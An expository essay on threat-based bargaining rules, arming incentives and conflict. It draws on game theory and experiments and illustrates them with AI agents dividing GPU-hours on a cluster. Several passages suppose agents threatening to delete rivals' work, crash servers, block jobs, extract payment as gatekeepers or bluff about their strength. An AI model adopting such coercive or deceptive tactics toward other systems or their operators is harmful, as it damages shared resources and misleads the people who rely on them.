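Player 1's share also depends on how much it would lose by taking the destructive action. If the action would leave player 1 with −1 instead of 0, the loss rises to two units, and player 1's share falls from 3 to 2.5. An older solution by Lloyd Shapley does not reflect this change. It starts from the payoff that each player can guarantee itself, which is 1 for player 1 and 0 for player 2 in both versions, so it gives them 3.5 and 2.5 either way. This in effect lets player 1 use one action to protect its own payoff and another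 to hold down player 2's, although it can take only one of them.

Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate the same difference with two firms that agree to share a market. Either firm could flood the market and wipe out the other's profit, so Shapley's solution divides the joint profit equally. Variable-threat bargaining also accounts for the cost of flooding the market, which is higher for the firm with higher production costs and makes its threat weaker. If the low-cost firm would earn 100 as a monopolist and the high-cost firm would earn 60, they get 70 and 30. For the same reason, an agent that pays more for each job has less to gain from threatening to flood a queue.

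### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai reach the same division in a different way. They split any two-player game with transferable utility into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each player's score is half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If a and b are the players' payoffs from some pair of actions, then

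a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

b = (a + b)/2 + (b − a)/2

The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, adds the best result in the cooperative part of the game, M/2, to the value of the competitive part, which is half the difference in payoffs that a player can secure through its choice of threat. This is the same formula as in Nash's variable-threat game.

Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

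| Vendor 1's location | Vendor 2's location | Vendor 1's profit | Vendor 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | $120 | $40 |
| Airport | Beach | $240 | $200 |
| Beach | Airport | $600 | $80 |
| Beach | Beach | $300 | $100 |

The largest total is $680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport, so the cooperative part gives each of them $340. In the competitive part, both choose the beach, where vendor 1 makes $200 more than vendor 2. Half of that difference, $100, is added to vendor 1's share and subtracted from vendor 2's, so the coco value is $440 for vendor 1 and $240 for vendor 2. To reach it, vendor 1 takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $160 a day.

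We get the same answer by starting from the threats. If both go to the beach, they make $300 and $100. The surplus from cooperating is $280, and adding half of it to each amount gives $440 and $240.

The vendors do worse if they cannot pay each other. Under Nash's rule they would then alternate between the two locations, and their average profits would be $420 and $140. Their total profit would fall by $120 because vendor 2 would no longer stay at the airport every day.

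According to Kalai and Kalai, the solutions of Nash, Raiffa, Selten, and Kalai and Rosenthal coincide for two players who have complete information and can make side payments. For such players, variable-threat bargaining is both a form of Nash bargaining and a threat-advantage rule.

Kalai and Kalai also derive the coco value from axioms, one of which requires that an agent never lose by having an additional action available. This seems reasonable for useful skills, and an arbitrator may want agents to reveal everything they can do. But the axiom applies equally to new ways of causing harm, which gives agents a reason to acquire them.

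The theory assumes that players can make binding agreements and side payments, and that they care only about their average payoff, not about risk. Private information also limits the theory. Kalai and Kalai show how to reach the coco value when players have private information that everyone can check after the game, such as a forecast of demand. Their method doesn't cover information that stays private, such as how much an agent really values a dataset.

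### The proportional power rule

Another way to divide by threat advantage, the proportional power rule, gives each agent a share equal to its chance of winning a conflict. If agent 1 would win with probability p, it gets a fraction p of the resource and agent 2 gets 1 − p. For example, if A has an 80% chance of winning against B, A gets 800 of the 1,000 GPU-hours.

Nash bargaining gives a different answer if we take the expected result of a conflict as the fallback. With the whole resource worth 1 and a destruction share of δ, the expected payoffs from conflict are

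d₁ = (1 − δ)p

d₂ = (1 − δ)(1 − p)

These add up to 1 − δ, which leaves a surplus of δ. Each agent gets half the surplus on top of its fallback, so agent 1's share is

δ/2 + (1 − δ)p

Under Nash bargaining, each agent's share is a weighted average of an equal share, with weight δ, and a share proportional to its power, with weight 1 − δ, where δ is the fraction of the resource that conflict would destroy. The division matches the proportional power rule if conflict destroys nothing, and is equal regardless of power if conflict destroys everything.

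The table shows A's share of the cluster for the illustrative destruction share of 0.4.

| A's chance of winning | Expected share from conflict | Nash bargaining | Proportional power rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The two rules give the same division when the agents are equally strong, and the difference grows as one becomes stronger. When A's chance of winning is 0.9, B gets 260 hours under Nash bargaining but only 100 under the proportional power rule. B still prefers 100 hours to fighting, since it could expect only 60 from a conflict.

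Both rules give each agent its expected payoff from conflict and then divide the 400 hours that peace saves. Nash bargaining divides these hours equally. The proportional power rule divides them in proportion to power, so when A's chance of winning a conflict is 0.8, A gets its expected 480 hours plus 320 of the 400. This rule in effect counts power twice, once in the conflict payoff and again in dividing the saved hours. An argument that agreements must reflect bargaining power supports counting it in the conflict payoff, but doesn't obviously support counting it again.

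Errors in p also have a larger effect under the proportional power rule. If the agents overestimate A's chance by 10 percentage points, A gets 100 extra hours, compared with 60 under Nash bargaining. This could be a problem because p may be hard to estimate for agents that have never fought.

The proportional power rule ignores how destructive a conflict would be, whereas Nash bargaining gives the weaker agent a larger share when a conflict would be more destructive. When A's chance of winning is 0.8, doubling the destruction share from 0.4 to 0.8 raises B's share from 320 hours to 440. B would therefore benefit from being able to make any fight more damaging, while A would want a fight to do as little damage as possible.

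Unlike the proportional power rule, Nash bargaining also takes into account the agents' attitudes to risk. A conflict is a gamble, and a cautious agent values a gamble at less than its average payoff. If A values x hours at √x, an 80% chance of 600 hours is worth the same to it as 384 hours for certain. This weakens A's position in Nash bargaining. The proportional power rule still gives A 800 hours, because it depends only on each agent's chance of winning.

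### Threats by groups of agents

With three or more agents, groups can make joint threats. Suppose A can easily beat B or C individually but would lose to the two of them together. Dividing the resources by individual strength would then give A too much.

Roger Myerson's *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* has every possible group choose a joint threat and then applies a rule that turns all the threats into a final settlement. Kohlberg and Neyman consider this approach and an earlier one by John Harsanyi quite complex, and they offer a simpler formula. It starts from the threat power of a group S. Imagine that all the agents in S act as one player and everyone else acts as a single opponent. The group's threat power, written T(S) here, is the largest lead in total payoff that S can guarantee itself over the rest:

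T(S) = max min (total payoff of S − total payoff of the others)

where S chooses its joint strategy to maximise the lead, and the others choose theirs to minimise it. If S can secure a lead of 300, the rest can't do better than to finish 300 behind, so their threat power is −300. The threat power of all the agents together is simply the largest total they can achieve.

To find agent i's share among n agents, we take the average threat power of all the groups of each size that include i, and then average these n numbers:

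share of i = (1/n) × [average over groups of 1 + average over groups of 2 + … + average over groups of n]

Suppose three agents have 900 units to divide. Agent A has a threat power of 300 by itself, and B and C have −500 each. The threat power of a pair is the negative of the remaining agent's. B and C together have −300, because A can secure a lead of 300 over them. A and B together have 500, and so do A and C.

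| Agent | Alone | Average of its two pairs | All three | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 500 | 900 | about 567 |
| B | −500 | 100 | 900 | about 167 |
| C | −500 | 100 | 900 | about 167 |

We can also understand the formula by imagining that the agents arrive in a random order. Each receives the threat power of the group containing itself and all the agents that arrived before it. Its share is the average of these amounts over all possible orders. In the example, A is equally likely to arrive first, second or third, and so to receive 300, 500 or 900.

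Kohlberg and Neyman prove that only this formula satisfies five axioms:

- The shares add up to the largest possible total.
- Agents in interchangeable positions get equal shares.
- An agent that gets nothing from any outcome and cannot affect anyone's payoff has a share of zero.
- If the agents play two unrelated games at once, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.
- If every group, including the full set of agents, has a threat power of zero, then every agent's share is zero.

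The formula also guarantees each agent at least what it could secure alone. For two agents with complete information, it reduces to Nash's variable-threat solution, and therefore to the coco value.

The formula can give a large share to an agent that has no use for the resource. Kohlberg and Neyman consider an official who gains nothing from any project but decides which ones may go ahead. If the official can approve every project and decides on each separately, the official gets half of the projects' total value. The share is much larger if several equally valuable projects compete for a single permit. With nine applicants, it is 90% of the value of one project, because the official loses almost nothing by refusing any one of them. An AI agent that controls access to a cluster could be in a similar position if nothing prevents it from taking payment.

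Dividing the official's authority can raise or lower the share of value that officials take. Suppose officials can only approve or reject all of a large number of equally valuable projects together. A single official gets about a quarter of the total value. Two officials get about 42% between them if both must approve, but only about a twelfth if either one's approval is enough. A designer can therefore limit the officials' share by giving agents several independent routes to a resource and not requiring several gatekeepers to agree.

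An agent can also lose out because others can hurt it, even if it has no decisions to make. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, two players must coordinate, and a third receives the same payoff as each of them. The best plan gives each player 2 units, but the third then transfers 2/9 of a unit to each of the others, in effect to stop them from coordinating badly on purpose. A value that resisted threats would have to rule out such transfers.

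Calculating the shares is hard with many agents. Twenty agents can form more than a million groups, and each group requires solving a separate zero-sum game. A designer could estimate the shares by sampling random orders of arrival, but would still need to know what each sampled group could do to the rest.

### Coalition threats as constraints

In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) treat threats by groups only as constraints. Like Nash, they subtract each agent's individual disagreement payoff and maximise the product of the gains, but they exclude any division where some group could make all its members better off by leaving. A group's threat to leave has no effect on the shares if leaving would not make all its members better off.

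The difference is clear in the earlier case where three agents share 1,000 hours and two of them, A and B, could run jobs without the third. Suppose that no other pair and no single agent could run any jobs, and that A and B could leave and divide the hours they can run together in any way. These calculations are illustrative.

| Hours A and B can run without C | Shares of A, B and C under Kohlberg and Neyman's formula | Shares under Vohra and Ray's rule |
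|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333, 333, 333 | 333, 333, 333 |
| 600 | 433, 433, 133 | 333, 333, 333 |
| 900 | 483, 483, 33 | 450, 450, 100 |

When A and B can run 600 hours without C, they have no reason to leave, because an equal three-way split already gives them 667 together. Vohra and Ray's rule therefore keeps the equal split. Under Kohlberg and Neyman's formula, C loses 200 hours from its equal share, because A and B could leave it with nothing. When the pair can run 900 hours, both methods reduce C's share, but Vohra and Ray's rule reduces it only by as much as is needed to make A and B stay.

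Outside options work the same way in alternating-offers bargaining. Vohra and Ray extend the idea to groups and describe the result as a pragmatic form of egalitarianism, in which the agents get as close to equality as they can without causing anyone to walk away.

Vohra and Ray then ask which threats a group could credibly make if it had to divide its own proceeds by the same rule. A and B would split their 900 hours equally, so they could only threaten to leave with 450 each. Giving one of them 450 hours is enough to prevent this, because that agent then has nothing to gain by leaving. The rule gives C and the remaining agent 275 hours each. C now does much better, but A and B get different shares despite being in identical positions, and the rule doesn't determine which of them gets more.

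The two approaches also cover different kinds of threat. A group in Vohra and Ray's basic model threatens to leave because its members would be better off. Kohlberg and Neyman's formula also gives a group a larger share for being able to hurt others, even if doing so hurts the group too. Vohra and Ray's approach fits agreements between AI agents that can only refuse to cooperate. If the agents can also crash servers or block each other's jobs, Kohlberg and Neyman's formula describes their bargaining power more fully, but it rewards them for being able to do damage.

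## Which rule makes agents spend more on threats?

If a stronger agent gets a larger share, each agent has a reason to spend resources on becoming stronger. When both do, their efforts largely cancel out, and both have used up resources they could have used productively. How much they waste depends on how much a small increase in strength changes the division, which varies by rule.

### Contest success functions

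Economists who study conflict use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's spending into its chance of winning. The simplest one works like a raffle, as Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, explain. If all tickets cost the same, a player's chance of winning is the money it spends divided by the money everyone spends. When agent 1 spends G₁ on arming and agent 2 spends G₂, agent 1's chance is

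p = G₁/(G₁ + G₂)

and if neither spends anything, each has an even chance. An agent that spends 300 hours against a rival's 100 wins with a probability of 75%.

Skaperdas describes a more general version, in which each side's spending is first raised to a power m. The larger m is, the more a lead in spending raises the chance of winning. Outspending a rival by three to one gives a 63% chance of winning when m is ½, and 90% when m is 2. Another common version uses the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio, so a one-unit lead gives the same chance of winning whether the agents are heavily or lightly armed.

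It is hard to know which version would suit AI agents. A small lead could matter a great deal if they arm by finding ways to get ahead in a scheduler's queue, but hardly at all if they arm by backing up files that a rival could delete. The raffle version is the easiest to work with.

### Arming for the 1,000 GPU-hours

Suppose A and B each have GPU-hours of their own, outside the contested 1,000, that they can spend on arming. This spending is sunk, so they can't recover it whether or not they fight. They simultaneously choose how much to spend, then divide the cluster peacefully under a rule both know in advance.

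Skaperdas solves this problem for a whole family of rules, in which an agent's share is

γp + (1 − γ)/2

The weight γ measures how closely the division follows the agents' chances of winning. It is 1 under the proportional power rule and 0 if the agents split the resource equally no matter how they arm. Under Nash bargaining with conflict as the fallback, γ is 1 − δ, the fraction of the resource that survives a conflict, which is 0.6 in the running example.

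Under the proportional power rule, A ends up with 1,000 × G₁/(G₁ + G₂) hours minus the G₁ hours it spent. It should keep arming until one more hour of spending brings in exactly one more hour of the cluster:

1,000 × G₂/(G₁ + G₂)² = 1

B faces the same condition with the two amounts swapped, so both agents spend the same amount, G. The left side then becomes 1,000/(4G), which equals 1 when G is 250 hours. Under the other rules, the benefit of arming is multiplied by γ, which is less than 1, so each agent spends 250γ hours.

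| Rule | γ | Each agent's arming | Each agent's share | Each agent's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional power rule | 1 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Nash bargaining over conflict payoffs | 0.6 | 150 | 500 | 350 |
| Nash bargaining with an equal, enforced fixed fallback | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Each agent gets 500 hours in all three cases, so arming gains them nothing. But neither can safely disarm alone. If A disarmed under the proportional power rule while B still spent 250 hours, A's share would drop to zero.

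If the fallback is fixed, agents can't change the division by arming, so none of them arm. This requires an operator that enforces the fallback. Whether an agreement between unarmed agents would hold without that enforcement is a separate question.

In this example, agents spend less on threats under Nash bargaining than under the proportional power rule only because conflict destroys some of the hours. If a fight destroyed 80% of the hours, each agent would spend 50 hours under Nash bargaining. If it destroyed none, each would spend 250, the same as under the proportional power rule.

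Agents that expect to fight would each spend 150 hours on arming, because the winner gets only the 600 hours that survive. They spend more when they expect to divide the hours peacefully under the proportional power rule. They still do better by settling, with a net payoff of 250 hours compared with 150 from fighting.

Several other features of the example affect the amounts:

- Decisiveness: if m were ½, arming would fall by half, to 125 hours under the proportional power rule and 75 under Nash bargaining. A scheduler that serves jobs in a partly random order might have this effect.
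- Uncertainty about the rule: Skaperdas notes that γ can also stand for a probability. If the agents think the operator is equally likely to impose an equal split or the proportional power rule, each spends 125 hours.
- The source of the hours: if arming uses up part of the contested 1,000 hours, spending under Nash bargaining rises from 150 hours to about 188, because the rival now bears half the cost. It stays at 250 under the proportional power rule, where the smaller prize exactly offsets the lower cost.

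### When one agent is stronger

Suppose, again for illustration, that an hour of arming by A is as effective as four hours by B. In equilibrium they still spend equal time arming, and A has an 80% chance of winning.

| Rule | Each agent's arming | A's net payoff | B's net payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional power rule | 160 | 640 | 40 | 680 |
| Nash bargaining over conflict payoffs | 96 | 584 | 224 | 808 |
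| Nash bargaining with an equal, enforced fixed fallback | 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Both agents arm less than before, since an extra hour changes the odds less when one side is already far ahead. The rules rank in the same order, but the agents no longer agree on which is best. A does best under the most wasteful rule, so it would oppose a switch to Nash bargaining unless B compensated it. B gains 184 hours from the switch and A loses 56, so B could more than make up A's loss and still be better off.

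*Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) separates the costs of preparing for a conflict from the costs of fighting it. In a lawsuit, for example, each side hires lawyers and gathers evidence before it knows whether the case will settle, and pays the extra costs of a trial only if it doesn't. Under Nash bargaining, the two sides prepare to a similar extent even if one is much stronger, unless their costs differ. If they expect to fight, their preparations differ much more. When the imbalance is large, they also prepare less than they would under bargaining, so expecting a deal can make agents spend more in advance than expecting a fight.

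### Threats that only cause harm

In these examples, arming improves an agent's chance of winning. Some abilities only leave the other agent worse off if talks fail, and for these the ranking of the rules can reverse.

Suppose A and B are equally strong, so each can expect 300 hours from a conflict. A then acquires, without using any resources, the ability to delete B's saved work if the talks fail. The deletion would cut B's fallback from 300 hours to 100 without making A more likely to win. Under Nash bargaining, A's share rises to (1,000 + 300 − 100)/2 = 600 hours, a gain of 100. Under the proportional power rule, A still gets 500 hours, because its probability of winning, p, hasn't changed.

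A would therefore spend up to 100 hours on this ability under Nash bargaining and nothing under the proportional power rule, and so would B. If each agent could spend 140 hours on a tool that threatens 300 hours of harm, both would do so, since the tool would be worth 150 hours whatever the other did. The two threats would cancel out, and each agent's total spending under Nash bargaining would be 290 hours, compared with 250 under the proportional power rule.

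The proportional power rule therefore removes the incentive to acquire such tools, but only if the agents follow it. The rule offers no protection if A can use the threat to make B abandon it.

For two players, the coco value matches Nash's variable-threat bargaining. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor argues that dividing gains by the coco value encourages everyone "to invent increasingly nasty ways to hurt their foes", even though nobody intends to use them. In Diffractor's example, one player gains an option that it doesn't care about but the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The first player can then demand $500 for not using it.

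Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that an additional action never makes an agent worse off, and argues against it using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car was built without a steering wheel, any sensible opponent will swerve. Adding a steering wheel makes that car's driver worse off, because the opponent can now demand that the driver swerve some of the time. More generally, an agent might pay to avoid a harm that the other side can't avoid causing, but refuse if the other side could choose not to cause it.

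Diffractor tentatively suggests a fallback in which each agent's action is the best response to the other's. This would exclude threats that an agent would be worse off carrying out. It wouldn't clearly exclude A's threat to delete B's work, because A loses nothing by deleting it. A reply to the post also argues that an agent free to choose its policy in advance could choose to drive straight ahead if bargaining failed, whether or not it had a steering wheel. The disagreement is about whether agents can commit to their threats.

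### Guns, butter and three bargaining solutions

The arming equilibrium above compares Nash bargaining with the proportional power rule. Anbarci and colleagues instead compare bargaining solutions with one another.

In the model, two agents dispute a piece of land. Each also has secure land of its own and a fixed amount of human capital, which it divides between making guns and productive labour. The agents want butter, which they produce from land and labour, both with diminishing returns. They first choose how many guns to make and cannot sign a binding contract to limit them. They then divide the disputed land using a known bargaining solution, with a winner-take-all fight as the fallback.

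Fighting destroys nothing in this model, although the agents have already given up labour to make guns. They still prefer to share the land because extra land brings diminishing returns, so a guaranteed half, for example, is worth more to them than a 50% chance of getting all of it.

Each agent has a threat payoff, which is what it can expect from a fight. It also has an ideal payoff, which is the most it could get from a deal that leaves the other agent no worse off than fighting. The three solutions use these payoffs in different ways:

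- Split-the-surplus gives both agents the same gain over their threat payoffs.
- Equal sacrifice makes both agents give up the same amount compared with their ideal payoffs.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses both payoffs, since it divides gains in proportion to each agent's best possible gain.

Anbarci and colleagues prove that identical agents make the most guns under split-the-surplus, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and the fewest under equal sacrifice. The agents' payoffs rise in the same order. Switching from one solution to another can help both agents because it changes how much they spend on guns. If the fallbacks and the feasible set were fixed, a switch could only help one agent at the other's expense.

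The proof compares the butter an agent loses by making one more gun with the land it gains. Identical agents each get half the land under all three solutions, so at any given level of arming, diverting labour to another gun reduces butter output by the same amount. The solutions differ only in how much extra land the gun brings.

Under split-the-surplus, a gun affects the division directly, by raising its owner's threat payoff and lowering the rival's. Under equal sacrifice, a gun affects the division only through the ideal payoffs, which change less. Suppose an extra gun for A lowers B's threat payoff by one unit of butter. B would now accept less land, and A's ideal deal would include the land that B gives up. But A already has most of the land in that deal, so the extra land adds less than one unit to A's output. The response under Kalai–Smorodinsky is a weighted average of the other two,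 so it lies between them.

Anbarci and colleagues use this result to explain why governments condemn threats while continuing to arm. For example, they cite Article 9 of the Japanese constitution, which renounces the threat or use of force, although Japan has self-defence forces. If such condemnations help maintain a norm of giving little weight to threats, they can reduce arming without ending it.

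The ranking may not hold when the agents differ greatly in their resources or technology, since there may be no solution that is best for both. In numerical tests, the ranking failed only when these differences were substantial, and neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai–Smorodinsky was ever best for both agents. Equal sacrifice also did better when the disputed land was important enough to the agents.

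The proof doesn't cover the Nash solution, because its mathematical form makes it hard to compare with the others. In simulations, it was closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky than to the other two.

### Why diminishing returns matter

The three solutions give the same result when utility is transferable. In the earlier case where A has an 80% chance of winning the 1,000 GPU-hours, the threat payoffs are 480 and 120 hours, and the ideal payoffs are 880 and 520.

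Split-the-surplus gives A 680 hours and B 320, just as Nash bargaining does. Under equal sacrifice, each agent gives up 200 hours from its ideal payoff, which gives the same division. Each agent's largest possible gain is 400 hours, so Kalai–Smorodinsky also gives them equal gains. Skaperdas points out that all symmetric bargaining solutions, including Nash's, coincide when the efficient agreements lie on a straight line. Replacing Nash bargaining with equal sacrifice would therefore not reduce arming in the running example.

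The choice of rule matters if the agents have diminishing returns and can't pay each other. Suppose A and B each have 100 units of effort to divide between arming and work. An agent's output is √(hours × effort spent on work), and the loser of a fight gets no hours, so it produces nothing. Fighting doesn't destroy any hours.

| Rule | Effort each agent spends on arming | Each agent's output |
|---|---|---|
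| Split-the-surplus | 45.3 | 165 |
| Nash bargaining | 35.4 | 180 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35.0 | 180 |
| Proportional power rule | 33.3 | 183 |
| Equal sacrifice | 26.8 | 191 |

Without any arming, each agent would produce 224. Nash bargaining is very close to Kalai–Smorodinsky, as in the simulations by Anbarci and colleagues.

The proportional power rule leads to slightly less arming than Nash bargaining here, which reverses their order in the running example. This is because extra hours are worth relatively little to an agent that already has half of them, so the Nash solution must move more hours for a given change in the fallbacks. Destruction reduces arming under Nash bargaining. If a fight destroyed 40% of the hours, arming would fall to about 27 units under Nash bargaining but stay at 33 under the proportional power rule. Arming is equal under the two rules in this example when a fight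 destroys about 11% of the hours. A designer who chooses Nash bargaining to discourage arming should therefore first check that conflict would be destructive enough.

### Adding trade to the model

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the comparison and includes Nash bargaining in the proof. In its model, two identical countries each spend part of a resource on guns and put the rest into a common pool that both claim. If they settle, each uses its share of the pool to make a different product, and they can then trade, which they can't do if they go to war.

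When the gains from trade are modest, arming is lowest under equal sacrifice, higher under Nash bargaining and highest under split-the-surplus. The Nash solution is in the middle because it depends both on the threat payoffs and on the rate at which one side's payoff falls as the other's rises. Under all three rules, countries arm less than they would if they expected war, in which case each would spend half its resource on guns.

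Large gains from trade change the ranking. These gains depend on how easily one country's product can replace the other's, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 2, a country values the whole pool without trade the same as half of it with trade. Below 2, it prefers half with trade, because it needs a partner with something to sell.

Arming then stops completely under equal sacrifice. Each country's ideal division leaves the other with enough to trade, and this division no longer depends on what either could win in a war. For elasticities between 1.5 and 2, split-the-surplus has one equilibrium with no guns and another with more guns than under Nash bargaining. Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, so it can be the worst of the three rules. This could matter for AI agents that depend on each other's output, such as one that prepares data and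 another that trains models on it.

### Laboratory experiments

Two experiments let people arm before they divided a resource. Neither varied the division rule, so they show how people respond to an incentive to arm but don't test the ranking of the rules.

Clarke and Sopher gave 107 students units that they could keep for defence or put into a shared pot. Pairs then made demands on the pot, and if the demands were incompatible, either player could concede. If neither did, a random draw gave one player everything, with odds that depended on the units kept for defence.

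In the raffle version of the contest, theory predicts that players with five units each will spend three on defence. They spent 3.33 on average, which was not significantly different. When one player had seven units and the other had three, the prediction was still three each, but they spent averages of 4.38 and 2.12. In the version based on the gap in spending, theory predicts that players with five units will spend four, but they spent 3.28. Clarke and Sopher describe their overall finding as overinvestment, but these results are more mixed. They point out that 28 of 30 earlier contest experiments found significant overspending.

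The players also settled in 40% of rounds, although the theory predicts that they never would. The prediction rests partly on a rule that players could demand only whole units. At the predicted spending, the pot contains five units and each player expects 2.5 from the draw, so both demand three. The researchers considered risk aversion and generosity as explanations but could not tell which was responsible.

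Smith, Houser and colleagues tested peaceful division under the proportional power rule in *The Costs of Conflict*. Their 108 participants competed in pairs for a resource worth 100 experimental dollars per round, in matches averaging about four rounds. Each player bought up to five units of arms at 10 dollars each. The pair could then share the resource in proportion to their arms and keep paying for those arms every round, or either player could start a fight. The winner of a fight kept whatever survived of the resource for the rest of the match, and neither player had to pay for arms again.

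| What a fight destroyed | Price of arms | Average units bought | How often players chose to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars per round | 10 | 3.85 | 72% |
| 10 dollars per round for each unit of arms | 10 | 3.03 | 38% |
| 10 dollars per round | 30 | 2.65 | 69% |
| 10 dollars per round for each unit of arms | 30 | 1.99 | 55% |

When fights became more destructive as arms increased, people bought fewer arms and fought less. They chose to fight about half as often when each unit of arms cost 10 dollars, but at 30 dollars the rate fell only from 69% to 55%. When destruction depended on arms and each unit cost 10 dollars, the researchers predicted that each person would buy two units, and the formula for the proportional power rule gives 2.5. Participants bought somewhat more than either.

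When arms cost more, people bought fewer of them in both cases, but open conflict barely changed in the first and rose from 38% to 55% in the second. An armed peace had become more expensive to maintain, so a single decisive fight looked better by comparison. The experimenters also rounded losses up to zero, which may have made fighting more attractive when arms were expensive. Their statistical test found no clear effect of this kind, but they did not rule it out.

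## When does an agreed division hold, and when do agents fight?

The arming calculations assumed that A and B would eventually settle, but that depends on what each could get by fighting. A division is self-enforcing if no agent expects more from open conflict than from its share. The calculations for A and B are again illustrative.

### Which divisions hold without an enforcer

An agent that would win a fight with probability p can expect a fraction p(1 − δ) of the resource from fighting, so a division holds only if the agent's share is at least that large. The range of divisions that hold is therefore exactly as wide as the amount a fight would destroy, which is 400 hours in the running example.

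In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) uses the term "bargaining range" for the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. In his example, two players can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon concludes that an explanation of a war has to show why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred, not just that fighting looked worthwhile.

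The proportional power rule and Nash bargaining with conflict as the fallback both give each agent its conflict payoff plus part of what the agents save by not fighting. Under either rule, the division is therefore self-enforcing as long as the agents agree on p.

An equal split holds only while the stronger agent's chance of winning a fight is at most 0.5/(1 − δ), or about 0.83 in the running example. The limit rises with δ, the share of the hours a fight would destroy. If a fight destroyed only 10% of the hours, an equal split would fail once A's chance rose above about 0.56. If it destroyed at least half, an equal split would always hold.

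A self-enforcing division gives no agent a reason to fight, but an agent may still have a reason to demand more. With an 80% chance of winning a fight, A gets 680 hours under Nash bargaining. A could demand 850, and B would still do better by accepting the remaining 150 than by fighting for an expected 120. The agents therefore need a convention for choosing among self-enforcing divisions, and they may fail to agree if they follow different conventions.

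### Peace between unarmed agents

When the operator enforced an equal, fixed fallback, neither agent spent anything on arming. If the operator stops enforcing it, an agent can gain by arming. Under the raffle formula, A could spend one hour on arming, be certain to beat an unarmed B, and take the 600 hours that survive the fight, which is more than the 500 it gets from an equal split.

A small amount of arming can remove this temptation. If B held five hours' worth of arms, A's best attack would be to spend about 50 hours on arming, which would give it a 91% chance of winning. After subtracting the hours spent on arms, A could expect about 495 hours, slightly less than it gets from peace. Both agents would need to hold some arms, and the amount depends on the contest formula.

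Deterrence can also become so expensive that the agents prefer to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that many models of war leave out this cost. A state that must keep paying to deter a rival may try to eliminate the rival instead. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war.

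Suppose A and B are equally strong and must spend resources on arms every day. One fight would settle who gets the cluster for ten days. The winner would no longer need arms but would lose 40% of the cluster's hours each day.

| Rule | Arming per day | Ten days of armed peace | Fighting on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional power rule | 250 | 2,500 | 2,750 |
| Nash bargaining over conflict payoffs | 150 | 3,500 | 2,850 |

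The last two columns show the hours each agent can expect to have left after arming. Under the proportional power rule, each day's division is self-enforcing on its own, but maintaining it for ten days uses more hours than a fight. This is consistent with the experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which participants sometimes fought more often when arms became more expensive.

### Matching the division to the balance of power

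The best argument for basing shares on threats is in Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996). In his model, two states take turns proposing how to divide some territory, and either can attack instead of continuing to bargain. Both know each side's chance of winning, but neither knows how damaging the other would find a war.

A change in power has two opposing effects in this model. A weaker state is more willing to accept any particular offer, but its rival demands more from it. Powell finds that war is least likely when the existing division of territory mirrors the balance of power. Political scientists had long disagreed about whether war is less likely when power is even or when one side is much stronger, but in Powell's model neither view is correct in general.

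In his main example, each side's cost of war is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the value of all the territory. Let g be the gap between a state's share and its chance of winning. The probability of war is then

g − g²

until the gap reaches one half, and it stays at 25% for larger gaps. If a state has an 80% chance of winning but holds only half the territory, the gap is 0.3 and the probability of war is 21%. With the 68% share that Nash bargaining gives A in the running example, the probability would be about 11%. With the 80% share that the proportional power rule gives, it would be zero.

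This favours the proportional power rule, but only if one side might lose very little from a fight. Powell notes in a footnote that there is no war if the gap is smaller than the smallest possible loss from fighting. In the running example, A and B know that a fight would destroy 400 hours, so if A's chance of winning is 0.8, all three divisions are safe, including the equal split. The model also treats power as fixed, so it leaves out the extra arming that the proportional power rule can encourage.

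The result also depends on how the parties bargain. Powell reports that in an earlier model by Fearon, the probability of war does not depend on the balance of power. In that model, one state seizes what it wants and the other must accept this or fight. A stronger state seizes more, which leaves the risk of war unchanged. Matching shares to power might therefore do little to prevent conflict between agents that can take resources without negotiating first.

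### Hidden strength

Agents may not know each other's chances of winning. Fearon argues that this doesn't explain a war by itself, because both sides could avoid the losses from fighting by sharing what they know. But each side also wants a better deal, which gives it a reason to mislead the other.

Suppose B has an even chance of winning but convinces A that its chance is 0.9. Its gain depends on the rule.

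| Rule | B's honest share | B's share if the bluff works | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional power rule | 500 | 900 | 400 |
| Nash bargaining over conflict payoffs | 500 | 740 | 240 |
| Equal, enforced fixed fallback | 500 | 500 | 0 |

A should ignore B's claims about its strength. If A made a better offer whenever B claimed to be strong, B would make that claim whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon shows that announcements generally don't reduce the risk of war when the side making them loses nothing by making them.

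He illustrates this with the crisis before the First World War. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to make such threats whether or not it meant them. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

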